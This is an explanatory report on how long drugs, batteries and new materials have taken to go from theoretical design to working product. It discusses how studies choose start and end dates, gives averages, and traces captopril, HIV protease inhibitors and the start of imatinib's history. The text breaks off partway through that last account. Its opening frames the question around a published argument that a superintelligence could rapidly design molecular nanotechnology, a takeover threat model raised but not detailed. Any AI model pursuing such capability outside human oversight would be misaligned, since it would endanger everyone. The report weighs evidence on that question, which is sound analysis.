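# How Long New Molecular Technologies Have Taken from Theoretical Design to Working Product

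## What counts as the time from design to working technology?

A molecular technology is a product whose function depends on a chosen arrangement of its atoms or molecules. Drugs are the most familiar kind. Others include battery electrodes, industrial catalysts, solar cells, shapes folded from DNA and motors made of single molecules. Researchers in these fields have often worked out on paper what to make, and why it should work, well before anyone could make it. How long it took to get from design to working product depends heavily on what one counts as "design" and "working".

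The question has become part of an argument about artificial intelligence. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed construction of machines atom by atom, which the engineer Eric Drexler analysed in *Nanosystems* (1992). In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could work out how to build such machines. The engineering looks to them mostly like a cognitive challenge, and they do not expect the testing to take very long. Critics expect years of laboratory work, however clever the designer. Nobody has built such machines, so the nearest evidence comes from past projects, which show how much of the time went into deciding what to make and how much into everything else. This evidence is indirect because people, not a superintelligence,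 did the designing.

### Five dates in one project

A theory-guided design is a choice of what to make, based on a model of how it should work and made before anyone tests it. For example, a chemist who knows the shape of a pocket in a protein might draw a molecule to fill it. Trying thousands of compounds on diseased cells and keeping the one that helps does not count, even if somebody later explains why it helped. Much real work falls in between. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, sorted 138 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2010 and 2014. They classed 34 as products of screening for a biological effect with no target in mind, and 64 as "targeted" (the other 40 were biologics, such as antibodies). Chemists used theory to choose the protein that a targeted drug should act on, then ran test-tube assays against it, but finding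 the molecule may still have taken a good deal of trial and error.

The table defines five dates that mark the progress of such a design. It applies them to a hypothetical project in which a chemist designs a membrane whose pores should let water through and hold back salt.

| Date | Meaning | Invented project | Years since concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Someone sets out what to make and why it should work | 1990: the chemist publishes the structure and the calculation | 0 |
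| First demonstration | The designed thing works at all, usually in a laboratory | 1996: a fingernail-sized film works for an hour | 6 |
| Reliable artifact | A version works repeatedly, for long enough, in the conditions of its intended use | 2007: a full-size unit runs for two years on seawater | 17 |
| First sale or approval | A customer buys it or a regulator permits it | 2010: a desalination plant buys one | 20 |
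| Wide use | A substantial share of the eventual users have it | 2021: a fifth of desalination plants use it | 31 |

This membrane could be said to have taken 6, 17, 20 or 31 years, depending on where the count starts and ends. An investor might count the 14 years from first demonstration to first sale. A historian of physics might count 46, starting from the 1975 theory of flow through narrow pores that the chemist relied on. The 17 years from concept to reliable artifact matter most for the dispute over nanotechnology, because a machine can work without being on sale.

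Published histories rarely give all five dates. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, give three for the rechargeable lithium-ion battery: invention in 1979, market introduction in 1991 and widespread commercialisation in 2006. They also warn against treating such dates as boundaries between separate, consecutive stages, because research on a product usually continues long after its first sale.

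### Where the years go

Elapsed time has five main uses. People gain knowledge that the design needs and nobody yet has; they choose a design; they learn to make it; they test it; and they wait for money, demand or permission. Design time, here, means only the part that goes on deciding what to make. For the invented membrane, the 17 years up to the reliable artifact might divide like this:

| Use of time | Period | Years |
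|---|---|---|
| Learning how water behaves in pores this narrow | 1990–1999 | 9 |
| Choosing the structure, then revising it | 1990–1992, 1997–1998 | 3 |
| Learning to make the film without defects | 1992–2004 | 12 |
| Testing | 1996–2007 | 11 |
| Waiting for money for a pilot plant | 2000–2003 | 3 |

The right-hand column adds up to 38 years, more than twice the time that passed, because some of the work overlapped. For the same reason, a designer who worked instantly would not have saved all three years of design time. Nobody could start making the film until 1992, so instant design might have saved up to two years at the beginning. The 1997 revision took place during making and testing and may not have delayed either. But a better designer might have picked a structure that was easier to make, saving years that the table lists under making. Better design could therefore have saved either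 more or less time than the three years recorded for design.

Medical researchers have faced the overlap problem in real projects. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, followed seven medical interventions, laying out research, testing, policy and practice as parallel tracks. They counted each track only until work on the next one began. A British study of screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms (swellings of the body's main artery) started in 1984 and reported in 1991, but it counts as five years rather than seven because a larger trial began in 1989. Counted this way, the periods for the antipsychotic drug olanzapine are 4, 2, 5, 5 and 4 years, which add up to the total of 20. The rule doesn't measure work that continued after the next track began, such as the discovery research on olanzapine, which continued after several human studies.

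Adding up phases can also give a misleading total when their lengths come from different studies. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and found few that measured the same thing. One much-cited figure, 17 years from original research to medical practice, came from adding up separate studies of separate phases. One of those studies found a delay of 6 to 13 years, so the total could be between 17 and 23 years.

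Morris and colleagues also separate delay that comes from the effort a task takes from waiting that adds nothing. A total includes both, and the waiting can be long. Gross and colleagues count 41 years from the invention of the combined-cycle gas turbine, a power plant that burns gas and recovers the waste heat, to its introduction to the British market in 1990. Manufacturers had already sold large ones in Japan and France in 1970. The British date reflects a wait for permission, because a European rule restricted the use of gas for generating electricity from 1975 to 1990.

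### How studies choose their start and end

The most explicit treatment of start and end dates comes from energy technology. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, study the formative phase, the early stage in which a technology becomes established enough for rapid growth in the market. They list three candidate starts: the first significant prototype, the first use outside a laboratory, and the first sale that begins a continuing series. For the end they list five kinds of evidence:

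- output or installed capacity reaches 10% of its eventual total;
- the size of a single unit reaches 10% of its eventual maximum;
- the number of competing firms peaks or falls sharply;
- cost falls by its largest percentage in a single year;
- 2.5% of potential users have adopted it.

They chose the start of serial sales and the 2.5% threshold because both fit the theory of how innovations spread, were available for nearly every case, and agreed reasonably well with the other markers. Their 16 technologies took an average of 22 years by that measure, and 75 years when measured from the earliest available start to the latest available end.

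Wind power shows how the gap arises. An inventor built the first wind turbine for electricity in 1887, but serial production in Denmark, the market studied, began only in 1977. Danish wind power passed the 2.5% mark in 1992, and its cost fell most steeply in 2002. The formative phase therefore lasted 15 years if measured from serial production to the 2.5% mark, or 115 years if measured from the first turbine to the steepest fall in cost.

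The preferred measure also starts too late to include design. It begins with serial sales, so it leaves out everything from the concept to the reliable artifact. Bento and Wilson name this missing early development as its main drawback, and their figures mostly show how long it takes to build a market. They had considered the alternatives in an interim report, *Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies* (2014), and found problems with each. A first prototype may leave serious technical trade-offs unsolved. Published lists of innovation dates ignore the research that came before, and their invention dates can also be odd. For example, the lists they used date both the stationary steam engine and the steamship to 1707, which gives the engine 5 years to first use and the ship 102.

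Other researchers have placed the start quite differently. Gross and colleagues begin with the first laboratory test of a prototype, which for the solar cell took place at Bell Laboratories in 1954. Physicists had established the underlying effect in selenium in the late 1870s, and starting there would add roughly 75 years. McNamee and colleagues count the scientific papers on a drug's target year by year and set the start where growth in the count accelerates most. For an overlapping set of drugs, this point falls on average 12 years before the key publication that another team had picked by judgement. Hanney and colleagues concede that any starting point is somewhat arbitrary and that the choice greatly affects the total. By their count, olanzapine took 20 years from discovery, but the full history they assembled, from early research to a recommendation by Britain's health guidance body,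 spans 28 years.

End dates are just as difficult to choose. Gross and colleagues define widespread commercialisation as the year when the number of products in use first reaches 20% of its peak. For the American car, that year is 1954, 69 years after its invention, when households ran 53 million vehicles, compared with 258 million in 2014. Bento and Wilson measure adoption against the number of households at the time, use the 2.5% threshold, and get 23 years for the American car. Much of the difference comes from twentieth-century growth in the American population and its income, which has little to do with how hard cars were to design.

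### Which projects reach the record

Careful dating cannot correct for projects missing from the record. Failed designs tend to leave few traces, and researchers who want good data choose successes. Gross and colleagues did so deliberately. Bento and Wilson leave failed innovations to future work. McNamee and colleagues sampled only approved drugs and say they do not know how many failures preceded them. An average from such samples measures how long successful designs took, but someone with a new design does not yet know whether it will succeed.

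Researchers can see the size of this selection bias by following discoveries forwards as well as tracing successful treatments backwards. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites work by Contopoulos-Ioannidis that did both. Only 25% of prominent basic-science papers with clear promise for treatment or prevention had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. Among discoveries that did reach patients, the median time to the first highly cited human study was 24 years. That median excludes discoveries that did not reach patients, so on its own it doesn't show how few of the promising papers had led to a trial.

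Hindsight distorts the start date. A historian who works back from a successful product can identify the idea that led to it, but at the time nobody could tell which of many rival ideas would succeed. The path then looks more direct than it was, and sometimes absurdly long. Comroe and Dripps, whose study appears in Morris and colleagues' table, traced medical advances back to earlier publications and got 306 years for the electrocardiogram. Lost records make the time look shorter, because citation indexes and memories reach back only so far. Morris and colleagues suspect that this limits many estimates, which may be why three teams who measured different stretches of medical research all got 17 years.

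Unfinished projects have no end date. If a researcher drops them, the slow cases disappear, especially from recent decades, where only the quick ones have had time to finish. Markets that are still growing cause a milder version of the same bias. Where the number of products in use has not yet peaked, Gross and colleagues use the current number instead, which dates the 20% mark too early.

Their list also includes LED lights, which had not yet reached widespread use by their definition. They date LEDs to 1992, and in 2016 LEDs made up 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes. They count the 24 years that had passed so far as the LED's full time, which gives a median of 32 years for all 13 technologies. Leaving LEDs out would raise the median to 35.5 years. In 2016, all anyone knew was that LEDs would take at least 24 years, which puts the median between 32 and 39 years, depending on how long LEDs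 eventually take.

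## How long do new molecular technologies take on average?

Published averages for drugs range from 8 to 44 years, mostly because researchers start counting at different events. Energy technologies took a median of 32 years in the one study that followed them from laboratory prototype to wide use, though few of its cases are molecular. The usual figure for new materials is 10 to 20 years, based on expert opinion and selected examples.

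### Counting from research on a drug's target

McNamee and colleagues borrowed an idea from the study of innovation: technologies mature along an S-shaped curve and seldom give good products until they are far along it. They took their counts of papers on each drug's target from PubMed, an index of medical research, and fitted the running totals to this equation:

log N = log L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

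Here N is the number of papers published by year t, L is the number at which the total would level off, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint of the growth period. On a logarithmic scale the curve starts flat, climbs and flattens again. "Initiation" is the point where the climb accelerates most, 1.32/r years before t₀, and the "established" point is where it decelerates most, 1.32/r years after t₀.

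If a target will eventually have 10,000 papers, it reaches initiation at about 7 papers and the established point at about 1,430 under this equation. An "established" target is therefore past its fastest proportional growth, but most of the papers on it have yet to be published.

The curve fitted the targets of 102 of the 138 drugs in the sample. Their median initiation year was 1974. The median time from initiation was 25 years to the established point, 28 years to the first clinical trial and 36 years to approval. The trials and regulatory review took a median of 8 years, with a range of 4 to 20.

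Initiation can come well before anyone could have designed the drug. Ivacaftor, a treatment for cystic fibrosis, acts on a protein that researchers discovered in the mid-1980s. Initiation on the curve falls in 1976, when geneticists were still looking for the disease's gene by tracing its inheritance in families. Ivacaftor's total therefore includes about ten years before chemists had a known protein to target.

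The measured start is even earlier when researchers count papers on a whole field. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017) applied the model to 138 cancer drugs, counting papers on broad subjects such as monoclonal antibodies and programmed cell death. Targeted drugs and biologics won approval an average of 44 years after initiation and 14 years after the established point. Drugs found by screening for a biological effect won approval an average of 34 years after initiation, about two years before the established point. Work on a broad field usually begins before work on any one target within it, so the 44-year average doesn't show that cancer drugs take longer than others.

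Other researchers have measured from a later starting point. Eder and colleagues began with the publication that identified a drug's target or a first promising compound, and Cockburn and Henderson began with a "key enabling discovery" (both cited by McNamee and colleagues). Sternitzke began when chemists first synthesised the drug (estimate cited in the review by Morris and colleagues).

| Count starts with | Drugs studied | Years to approval or sale |
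|---|---|---|
| Growth of research on a broad field | Targeted and biologic cancer drugs | 44 (average) |
| Growth of research on the target | 102 drugs approved 2010–2014 | 36 (median) |
| Key enabling discovery | 21 high-impact drugs, 1965–1992 | 25 (average) |
| Paper identifying the target or first compound | First-in-class drugs, 1999–2013 | 22 (median) |
| Synthesis of the drug | US drugs, from a literature review | 11.5 |
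| First clinical trial | 102 drugs approved 2010–2014 | 8 (median) |

The rows come from different samples, so subtracting one from another does not give the length of a stage. Still, the table suggests that much of the time in the longest totals passed before the drug molecule existed. Some of that time was spent on design and some on biology that chemists needed first. In some years, nobody may have been trying to make a drug.

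### Does maturity make a drug succeed?

None of the 102 drugs won approval before research on its target reached the established point, and 73 entered trials only after that point. Those 73 averaged 8.5 years from first trial to approval, while the 29 that entered trials earlier averaged 11.5 years. McNamee and colleagues suggest that speeding up research on targets could save more time than speeding up trials. That would follow if immature knowledge of the target caused the delay, but they say they cannot show this from their data.

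The sample has no failed drugs, which is one reason for doubt. If many drugs failed after early trials and just as many after late ones, maturity would not have improved the odds. The curve-fitting may also have removed exceptions. McNamee and Ledley explain that the model cannot handle a field that is still growing exponentially, because such a field has no established point yet. The study of 2010–2014 approvals left out 19 drugs whose targets did not follow the S-curve. If research on any of those targets was still growing exponentially, the method excluded a drug that was approved before its target was established.

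Some of the three-year difference in trial length would also appear even if maturity had no effect. All the drugs won approval within the same five years, so those that spent longer in trials must generally have started earlier. For example, if two drugs were approved in 2012 and both targets became established in 2002, a drug that needed 8 years of trials would have entered them in 2004, after its target was established, and one that needed 12 years would have entered them in 2000, before its target was established. The slower drug would fall into the "before" group simply because it was slow. How much of the three years this explains can't be determined from the published averages.

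Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a promising target attracts money and laboratories, which publish more papers about it. Some fields began with a drug. Cancer research on microtubules (protein fibres that cells need to divide), for example, grew rapidly when researchers studied how the vinca alkaloids, compounds from the periwinkle plant, act on tumours. In such cases, the growth in papers partly reflects interest in an existing drug.

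McNamee and Ledley also consider whether publication slows because a drug is approaching approval. They answer that 68% of the drugs found by screening won approval before the established point, so progress towards approval cannot be enough on its own to slow publication. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open whether a promising drug speeds up the earlier growth in publications.

Their best evidence that knowledge matters is the contrast between kinds of drug. Of the targeted and biologic products, which depend on understanding a target, 86% came after the established point. But these products became common only from the late 1980s, whereas screening had supplied cancer drugs for decades. Older drugs tend to fall earlier on any curve that rises with time, so the dates may explain part of the contrast. Chemists presumably cannot aim at a protein they don't know about, but the averages don't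 show how much more they need to know before a drug can succeed.

### Following discoveries forwards and backwards

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) avoids the missing failures by starting with promises. It followed 101 papers, published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading basic-science journals, that clearly claimed a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002:

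- 27 had led to a published randomised trial;
- 19 had led to a trial with a favourable result;
- 5 had led to a licensed use;
- 1 had come into extensive use.

This group has no median time to a trial because fewer than half of the findings had led to one. Findings with no published human study within 10 to 12 years seldom got one later. Testing in people came about eight times as fast (95% confidence interval 3 to 19) when an author of the original paper worked in industry. Companies may have sped up the work, or they may have chosen the findings that were easiest to turn into treatments.

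*Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2008, quoted in Science-Based Medicine) looked at treatments and preventive measures that had at least one study claiming a benefit and cited more than 1,000 times. It traced each one back to the earliest paper or patent on making or isolating the substance. The 24-year median mentioned earlier is the time from that paper or patent to the highly cited study, and the middle half of cases took 14 to 44 years. Counting from the first substance of the same class raised the median to 27 years.

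These medians include treatments whose claimed benefits were contradicted or found to be smaller in later studies. The median for those treatments was 44 years, compared with about 17 for the rest. Vitamin E and oestrogens, for example, had been available for decades before observational studies reported that they had implausibly large effects on survival. Their long gaps come from new claims about old substances and are a poor measure of how long it takes to develop something that works.

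The 17-year median is not evidence for the better-known claim that research takes 17 years to reach medical practice. Morris and colleagues found three estimates of 17 years for that claim. One was the total from adding up separate phases. For another, a team traced citations back through four generations of papers on the care of newborn babies and got 13 years for artificial surfactant, which helps premature lungs to expand, 21 for feeding through a vein, and 17 for three other advances. The third measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale.

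Morris and colleagues also found it especially hard to find measurements of how long basic research takes and how long it then takes to get a product ready for testing in people. Most design happens in those stages, so the literature on delays has the least data on the stages most relevant to this report. *Medical Research*, from the British health economics institute OHE, describes a later attempt to make such studies comparable by using 11 standard calibration points, starting with the start of the key research study. It says that much remains to be done.

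### Energy technologies

Gross and colleagues found that technologies took 20 to 69 years to go from laboratory prototype to widespread commercialisation. Getting to market took 5 to 37 years, and spreading took another 8 to 46. The median for each stage was 18 years. Technologies for generating electricity had a median total of 43 years, compared with 27 for batteries, lighting and consumer products. Power stations last for decades, so their owners have little reason to replace them quickly. Products that replaced an existing one tended to spread faster than those that needed a new market. With only 13 cases, these differences are only suggestive.

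The list includes cars, cash machines and nuclear power, so its median of 32 years is a poor guide to molecular technology. Three entries clearly fit that description:

| Technology | Years from prototype to market | Years from prototype to wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion battery | 12 | 27 |
| LED light | 10 | at least 24 |
| Grid-connected solar cell | 37 | 55 |

Even the first column can greatly overstate how long it took to make something that worked. The 37 years for solar cells run from the Bell Laboratories cell of 1954 to the German market for grid electricity in 1991. But in 1955 Bell Laboratories built an outdoor solar module to power telephone lines in Georgia, so the solar cell was a working product for most of those 37 years.

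### Where "10 to 20 years" for new materials comes from

The most prominent source for this figure is the National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011), a White House paper that launched a programme to develop materials at least twice as fast. It puts the time from initial research to first use at "typically about 10 to 20 years". No study supports the range. The paper's only example is the lithium-ion battery, for which it gives 20 years from laboratory concept to wide adoption, which comes later than first use.

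The range predates the White House paper, which quotes a 2008 report by the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, that expressed the hope of cutting the development cycle "from its current 10-20 years to 2 or 3 years". The National Academies' *Setting the Scene* gives 15 to 20 years from invention to widespread adoption. The upper figure goes back at least to a 1995 article in *Technology Review*, in which Thomas Eagar, a materials engineer at MIT, listed nine materials from the mid-nineteenth century onwards that took about 20 years from discovery to market.

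Nine chosen examples show that 20-year delays happen, but not how common such delays are. Quick examples are just as easy to choose. The neodymium-iron-boron magnet went into commercial production in 1986, two years after researchers discovered it. A lead-free solder of tin, silver and copper, invented in 1994, became the world standard in electronics 12 years later. Both met an existing need, and the solder required only modest changes in factories.

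Later official documents repeated the figure with different end points. The Executive Office of the President's *Progress on Materials Genome Initiative* (2012) gave "20 years or more" for a newly discovered material to enter commercial products. The Department of Energy's *Advanced Materials Manufacturing* (2016) gave "10-20 years or more" from discovery to initial commercialisation.

As part of the programme, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was supposed to establish how long new materials took to reach the market, so that others could judge whether the programme had halved that time. NIST's *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016) reports that there was no consistent way to measure this across materials and industries. It proposes four stages, each with a defined start and end, and applies them to a high-strength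 steel and a toughened glass. In both cases the developers had used existing knowledge to work towards a target, so NIST renamed the first stage from "discovery" to "design". For a separate planning study, NIST asked experts for "generic estimates" of how long each stage takes, which would again give informed opinion instead of a measured average. Ten to 20 years is therefore plausible for many materials, but the evidence that it is typical is weak.

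The figure also doesn't show what causes the delay, and people who accept it disagree about the cause. The National Science and Technology Council partly blames reliance on intuition and trial and error, which better computation could reduce. In *Beating the System* (2005), a doctoral thesis that Eagar supervised, Musso examined the commercial histories of the most successful plastics and attributed their delays mainly to the plastics' technical shortcomings and the difficulty of changing the chain of firms that would make and use the products. Plastics were first used in simple products, such as acrylic highway reflectors, and took longer to enter products where more of the supply chain had to change. Better design might have fixed some of the shortcomings, but manufacturers would still have had to learn how to process each plastic and how it failed in use.

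## How long did drugs designed from theory take?

The histories of individual drugs show what people were doing in any given year, which averages can't. Three are especially well documented: captopril, which lowers blood pressure; saquinavir, the first of the HIV drugs known as protease inhibitors; and imatinib, which treats a form of leukaemia. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each of them five or six years after chemists first made or described the molecule. The time between researchers identifying the protein that the drug blocks and chemists making or describing the molecule varied much more, from 5 to 21 years.

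### How structure-based design works

All three drugs block enzymes, which are proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions. The molecule that an enzyme acts on, its substrate, fits into a cleft called the active site. Pockets in the cleft hold the substrate in place while a few reactive atoms carry out the reaction. A drug that fits the cleft more tightly than the substrate and doesn't react will keep the substrate out.

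In structure-based drug design, chemists shape a molecule to fit the enzyme's cleft. They locate the cleft's pockets and reactive atoms, draw a molecule that should touch as many of them as possible, make it, and measure how little of it stops the enzyme. If a change they expected to strengthen binding weakens it, they revise their picture of the cleft and draw another molecule. Where they can, they also crystallise the enzyme with the molecule inside it and calculate the positions of the atoms from how the crystal scatters X-rays.

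Besides fitting the cleft, the molecule must get through the gut and liver in sufficient amounts and must not affect most other proteins.

For much of the twentieth century, chemists could not use this method because they could not see the cleft. Blundell (2017), in *Protein crystallography and drug discovery*, recalls that Max Perutz spent 22 years on haemoglobin before first seeing its structure in 1960. Dorothy Hodgkin worked on insulin for 35 years before solving its structure. One of the first attempts to design new molecules from a protein's structure used haemoglobin, with results published in 1976. By then, two researchers at the American drug company Squibb had designed captopril for an enzyme whose structure nobody knew.

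### Captopril

Angiotensin-converting enzyme (ACE) cuts two amino acids off the end of a chain of ten. The remaining eight form a hormone that narrows blood vessels and raises blood pressure. Researchers identified the enzyme in 1954, but in the late 1960s most specialists still doubted that it mattered in ordinary high blood pressure. In 1967 John Vane, a consultant to Squibb, suggested that someone there look for ways to block it, and David Cushman, an enzymologist, volunteered.

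Cushman first needed a way to measure ACE's activity. *Design of angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors* (Cushman and Ondetti, 1999) explains that laboratories judged it by how strongly the enzyme's product made muscle contract, which was laborious and gave no exact figure. Cushman developed a test that measured the absorption of light instead.

The first good ACE inhibitors came from snake venom. *Sérgio Ferreira and Bothrops jararaca at the Royal College of Surgeons, London* (Bakhle and Ferreira, 2023) describes how Sérgio Ferreira brought an extract of Brazilian pit viper venom to Vane's laboratory while studying a different hormone. To the group's surprise, the extract also blocked ACE. In 1968 Squibb asked Miguel Ondetti's team of chemists to find the active ingredients, which turned out to be peptides, short chains of amino acids. The team had to learn to isolate and sequence natural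 peptides before it could make the most useful one, teprotide, in quantity.

Doctors gave teprotide to patients in the early 1970s, and it lowered their blood pressure, which showed that blocking ACE was worthwhile. But teprotide worked only by injection, so it was useless for a condition that needs daily treatment for years. Ondetti's team modified it extensively but could not make it work by mouth. Bryan reports in *From snake venom to ACE inhibitor* that Squibb's scientists also tested about 2,000 other structures between 1970 and 1973 without finding what they wanted. The company shelved the project and gave Ondetti and Cushman other work. Cushman recalled in an interview published by the Lasker Foundation that they kept working on ACE part-time.

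On 13 March 1974 they discussed a paper, about a year old, on an inhibitor of another enzyme, carboxypeptidase A. This digestive enzyme removes the last amino acid from a protein chain. Crystallographers had published its structure in 1967. Its active site has a positively charged group that grips the free end of the chain, a pocket for the last amino acid's side group, and a zinc ion that helps break the bond.

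Cushman and Ondetti already had evidence that ACE worked like carboxypeptidase A. Chemicals that bind metals stopped it, and adding zinc, cobalt or manganese restarted it. It did not cut chains whose free end lacked the usual acid group. They therefore sketched ACE with pencil and paper as a version of carboxypeptidase A in which the charged group and the zinc sat one amino acid further apart, because ACE removes two amino acids instead of one.

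The inhibitor in the 1973 paper, benzylsuccinic acid, resembles the amino acid that carboxypeptidase A removes, but has an extra carboxyl group (a carbon atom bonded to two oxygens). Cushman and Ondetti guessed that this extra group bound the enzyme's zinc. If so, a slightly longer molecule should bind the zinc in ACE. Their first attempt, succinyl-proline, had a carboxyl group for the zinc and ended in proline, the amino acid at the end of the venom peptides. It blocked ACE only weakly but was specific to it.

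The work on venom peptides had also shown that ACE binds best to chains ending in alanine and then proline. Adding one small carbon group made the molecule resemble that pair, and the new version worked by mouth in rats with high blood pressure. In the model, the molecule touched the enzyme at five points, so the researchers tested each contact by removing the group responsible and measuring how much potency was lost. Only the contact with the zinc left room for improvement. They tried other groups that bind zinc, and replacing the carboxyl with a sulfhydryl group (a sulfur atom bonded to a hydrogen) raised potency 1,000-fold. Cushman remembered suspecting a dilution error and repeating the test several times before believing the result.

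The new molecule was captopril. Bryan says it took 18 months from the March discussion and 60 compounds, or roughly one compound every nine days. The work could go that fast largely because Squibb's researchers had spent much of the previous seven years building the test, gathering evidence that ACE contains zinc, and learning which amino acids it prefers. The 2,000 failed compounds seem to have contributed little. Reading the 1973 paper when it came out could have saved some months, and thinking of the inhibitor independently might have saved more.

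Squibb began clinical trials in 1977. According to the database DrugCentral, the FDA approved the drug on 6 April 1981, seven years after it was designed and almost six years after the molecule was made.

Captopril worked in 1981, but several more years passed before doctors could prescribe it routinely and at the right dose. Some very ill patients on high doses had developed rashes or changes in their white blood cells, and nobody knew how common the blood problem was. According to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, the FDA at first restricted captopril to last-resort use. It lifted this restriction for patients with normal kidneys after a further review of nearly three years, which found one case of the blood problem among more than 8,600 such patients. The recommended doses were also far too high. Bryan reports that an American group started patients on 400 to 1,000 milligrams a day and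 later managed most of those with normal kidneys on 50 to 150. Nobody had noticed that the original dose-finding studies took place during a temporary phase of resistance that follows the first dose in many patients.

It took even longer to see captopril in ACE itself. *Advances in the structural basis for angiotensin-1 converting enzyme (ACE) inhibitors* (Acharya, Gregory and Sturrock, 2024) dates the first crystal structure of one of the enzyme's two active parts to 2003, and the first structure containing captopril to 2004. Chemists had designed a successful drug from a rough model about 30 years before anyone could check the model directly.

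### HIV protease inhibitors

HIV makes several of its proteins as one long chain, which an enzyme called HIV protease cuts into working parts. New virus particles can't infect cells unless the enzyme makes the cuts in the right order. Researchers recognised this enzyme with the help of a theory about the stomach enzyme pepsin and its relatives. Each half of these enzymes contains the same short sequence of amino acids, so in 1978 Blundell and others proposed that they had evolved from a smaller protein that worked in pairs. In 1985 another team reported that sequence in the proteases of retroviruses, the family to which HIV belongs. The viral enzyme looked like the smaller protein Blundell and others had proposed, so two copies would have to join to make a working enzyme.

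Researchers used this relationship to build a model of the enzyme in 1987. Three groups determined crystal structures in 1989, and the first structure with an inhibitor in place followed later that year (Weber, Wang and Harrison, *HIV Protease*, 2021).

Chemists already had a good idea of what an inhibitor should look like. A protease of this kind breaks a protein chain by adding water to the bond between two amino acids. The carbon atom in that bond briefly has four neighbours instead of three before the chain breaks. This arrangement is close to the transition state, the least stable point in the reaction, which the enzyme binds much more tightly than it binds the intact chain. A stable molecule of the same shape should therefore lodge in the active site.

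To make one, chemists replaced the bond that the enzyme would cut with one it couldn't cut. They put a hydroxyl group (an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen) there, where the short-lived arrangement also has one. The hydroxyl binds to the two amino acids that do the cutting, as *HIV-1 Protease: Structural Perspectives on Drug Resistance* describes.

Drug companies had learned this method on renin, a human enzyme of the same family that acts one step before ACE in controlling blood pressure. Researchers had been designing renin inhibitors since the late 1970s, and from 1983 they had a computer model of renin based on related fungal enzymes. *Molecular Basis for Drug Resistance in HIV-1 Protease* credits this experience and the early crystal structures with greatly helping the development of the first HIV protease inhibitors. Counting from 1985 therefore leaves out several years of work on the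 method.

Saquinavir, from the Swiss company Roche, was the first of these drugs. Researchers described it in 1990 and the FDA approved it in December 1995. Weber and colleagues say that chemists based it on structures of the protease with inhibitors bound to it, but *Current and Novel Inhibitors of HIV Protease* traces the design to the enzyme's unusual ability to cut chains just before a proline. The second account fits the dates better, because the first structure of the HIV enzyme with an inhibitor appeared only late in 1989. Crystal structures had a clearer role in some later drugs. According to *Applications of Click Chemistry in the Development of HIV Protease Inhibitors*, chemists shaped ritonavir to match the symmetry of the paired enzyme and refined nelfinavir by repeatedly crystallising the protease with trial molecules inside. By 1997 four protease inhibitors had reached the market.

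Saquinavir blocked the enzyme very well in the laboratory, but patients absorbed less than 4% of a dose and their livers quickly broke down much of that. Roche brought out a soft capsule to improve absorption, then withdrew it from the American market in 2006 because patients tolerated it poorly. The lasting solution was to give saquinavir with ritonavir, which slows its breakdown in the liver.

In 1998, two years after the FDA approved ritonavir, an unexpected crystal form appeared in the capsules made by Abbott Laboratories. Molecules of the same compound can sometimes pack into crystals in more than one way, and a new packing may appear only after years of production. The new form of ritonavir dissolved much less readily than the known one, so batches failed their quality tests and Abbott could no longer supply the capsules. Patients had to take a liquid version until Abbott introduced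 a new capsule in 1999. The molecule still fitted the protease as well as before, but designing it to fit the enzyme had not shown how it would pack in a solid.

The virus also evolved resistance. HIV copies itself quickly and makes many errors, so some copies have a slightly different protease. If the difference makes the drug bind less tightly but leaves the enzyme working, those copies multiply while the patient takes the drug. Chemists designed a later inhibitor, darunavir, to bind mainly to the protein's backbone, which mutations can't easily alter. The FDA approved it in 2006. In 2007 researchers reported a darunavir-resistant protease from a patient. It had about 20 altered amino acids and bound the drug 8,200 times less tightly than the normal enzyme.

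Doctors overcome much of this resistance by combining drugs that attack different parts of the virus's life cycle. Weber and colleagues call these combinations highly effective, so reliable treatment depended on other drugs as well as the design of each protease inhibitor.

### Imatinib

Chronic myeloid leukaemia is a blood cancer. With the older chemotherapy drugs, only about 10 to 20% of patients survived for ten years. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed that patients' cancer cells contained an abnormally short chromosome, now called the Philadelphia chromosome. In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that two chromosomes had exchanged pieces. In the mid-1980s, several groups found that the exchange joins parts of two genes, BCR and ABL. The joined gene makes an overactive tyrosine kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate to other proteins, and this overactivity makes the cell keep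 dividing. *Does the pursuit of scientific excellence serve or hamper translational medical research* dates the identification of the BCR-ABL protein to 1986.

Even then, many researchers doubted that BCR-ABL caused the disease. Experiments in 1990 removed much of that doubt by showing that the joined gene alone could give mice leukaemia. Many also thought a useful drug was impossible. All kinases take their phosphate from the same molecule, ATP, so a drug that blocked the ATP pocket of one seemed likely to block hundreds of others. And cancer cells have many genetic faults, so correcting one might not help.

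Nicholas Lydon set up a tyrosine kinase programme at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy in 1986, and the team tested large collections of chemicals for ones that blocked these enzymes. *From fatal disease to functional cure* (Hochhaus, Talpaz and colleagues, 2026) says that imatinib's starting compound was one of thousands in a search for inhibitors of protein kinase C, a different enzyme. *Exploring the chemotherapeutic potential of currently used kinase inhibitors* says that the company found the drug while looking for ways to block a growth-factor receptor. Both accounts could be right if chemists adapted the starting compound for the receptor before they turned to BCR-ABL.

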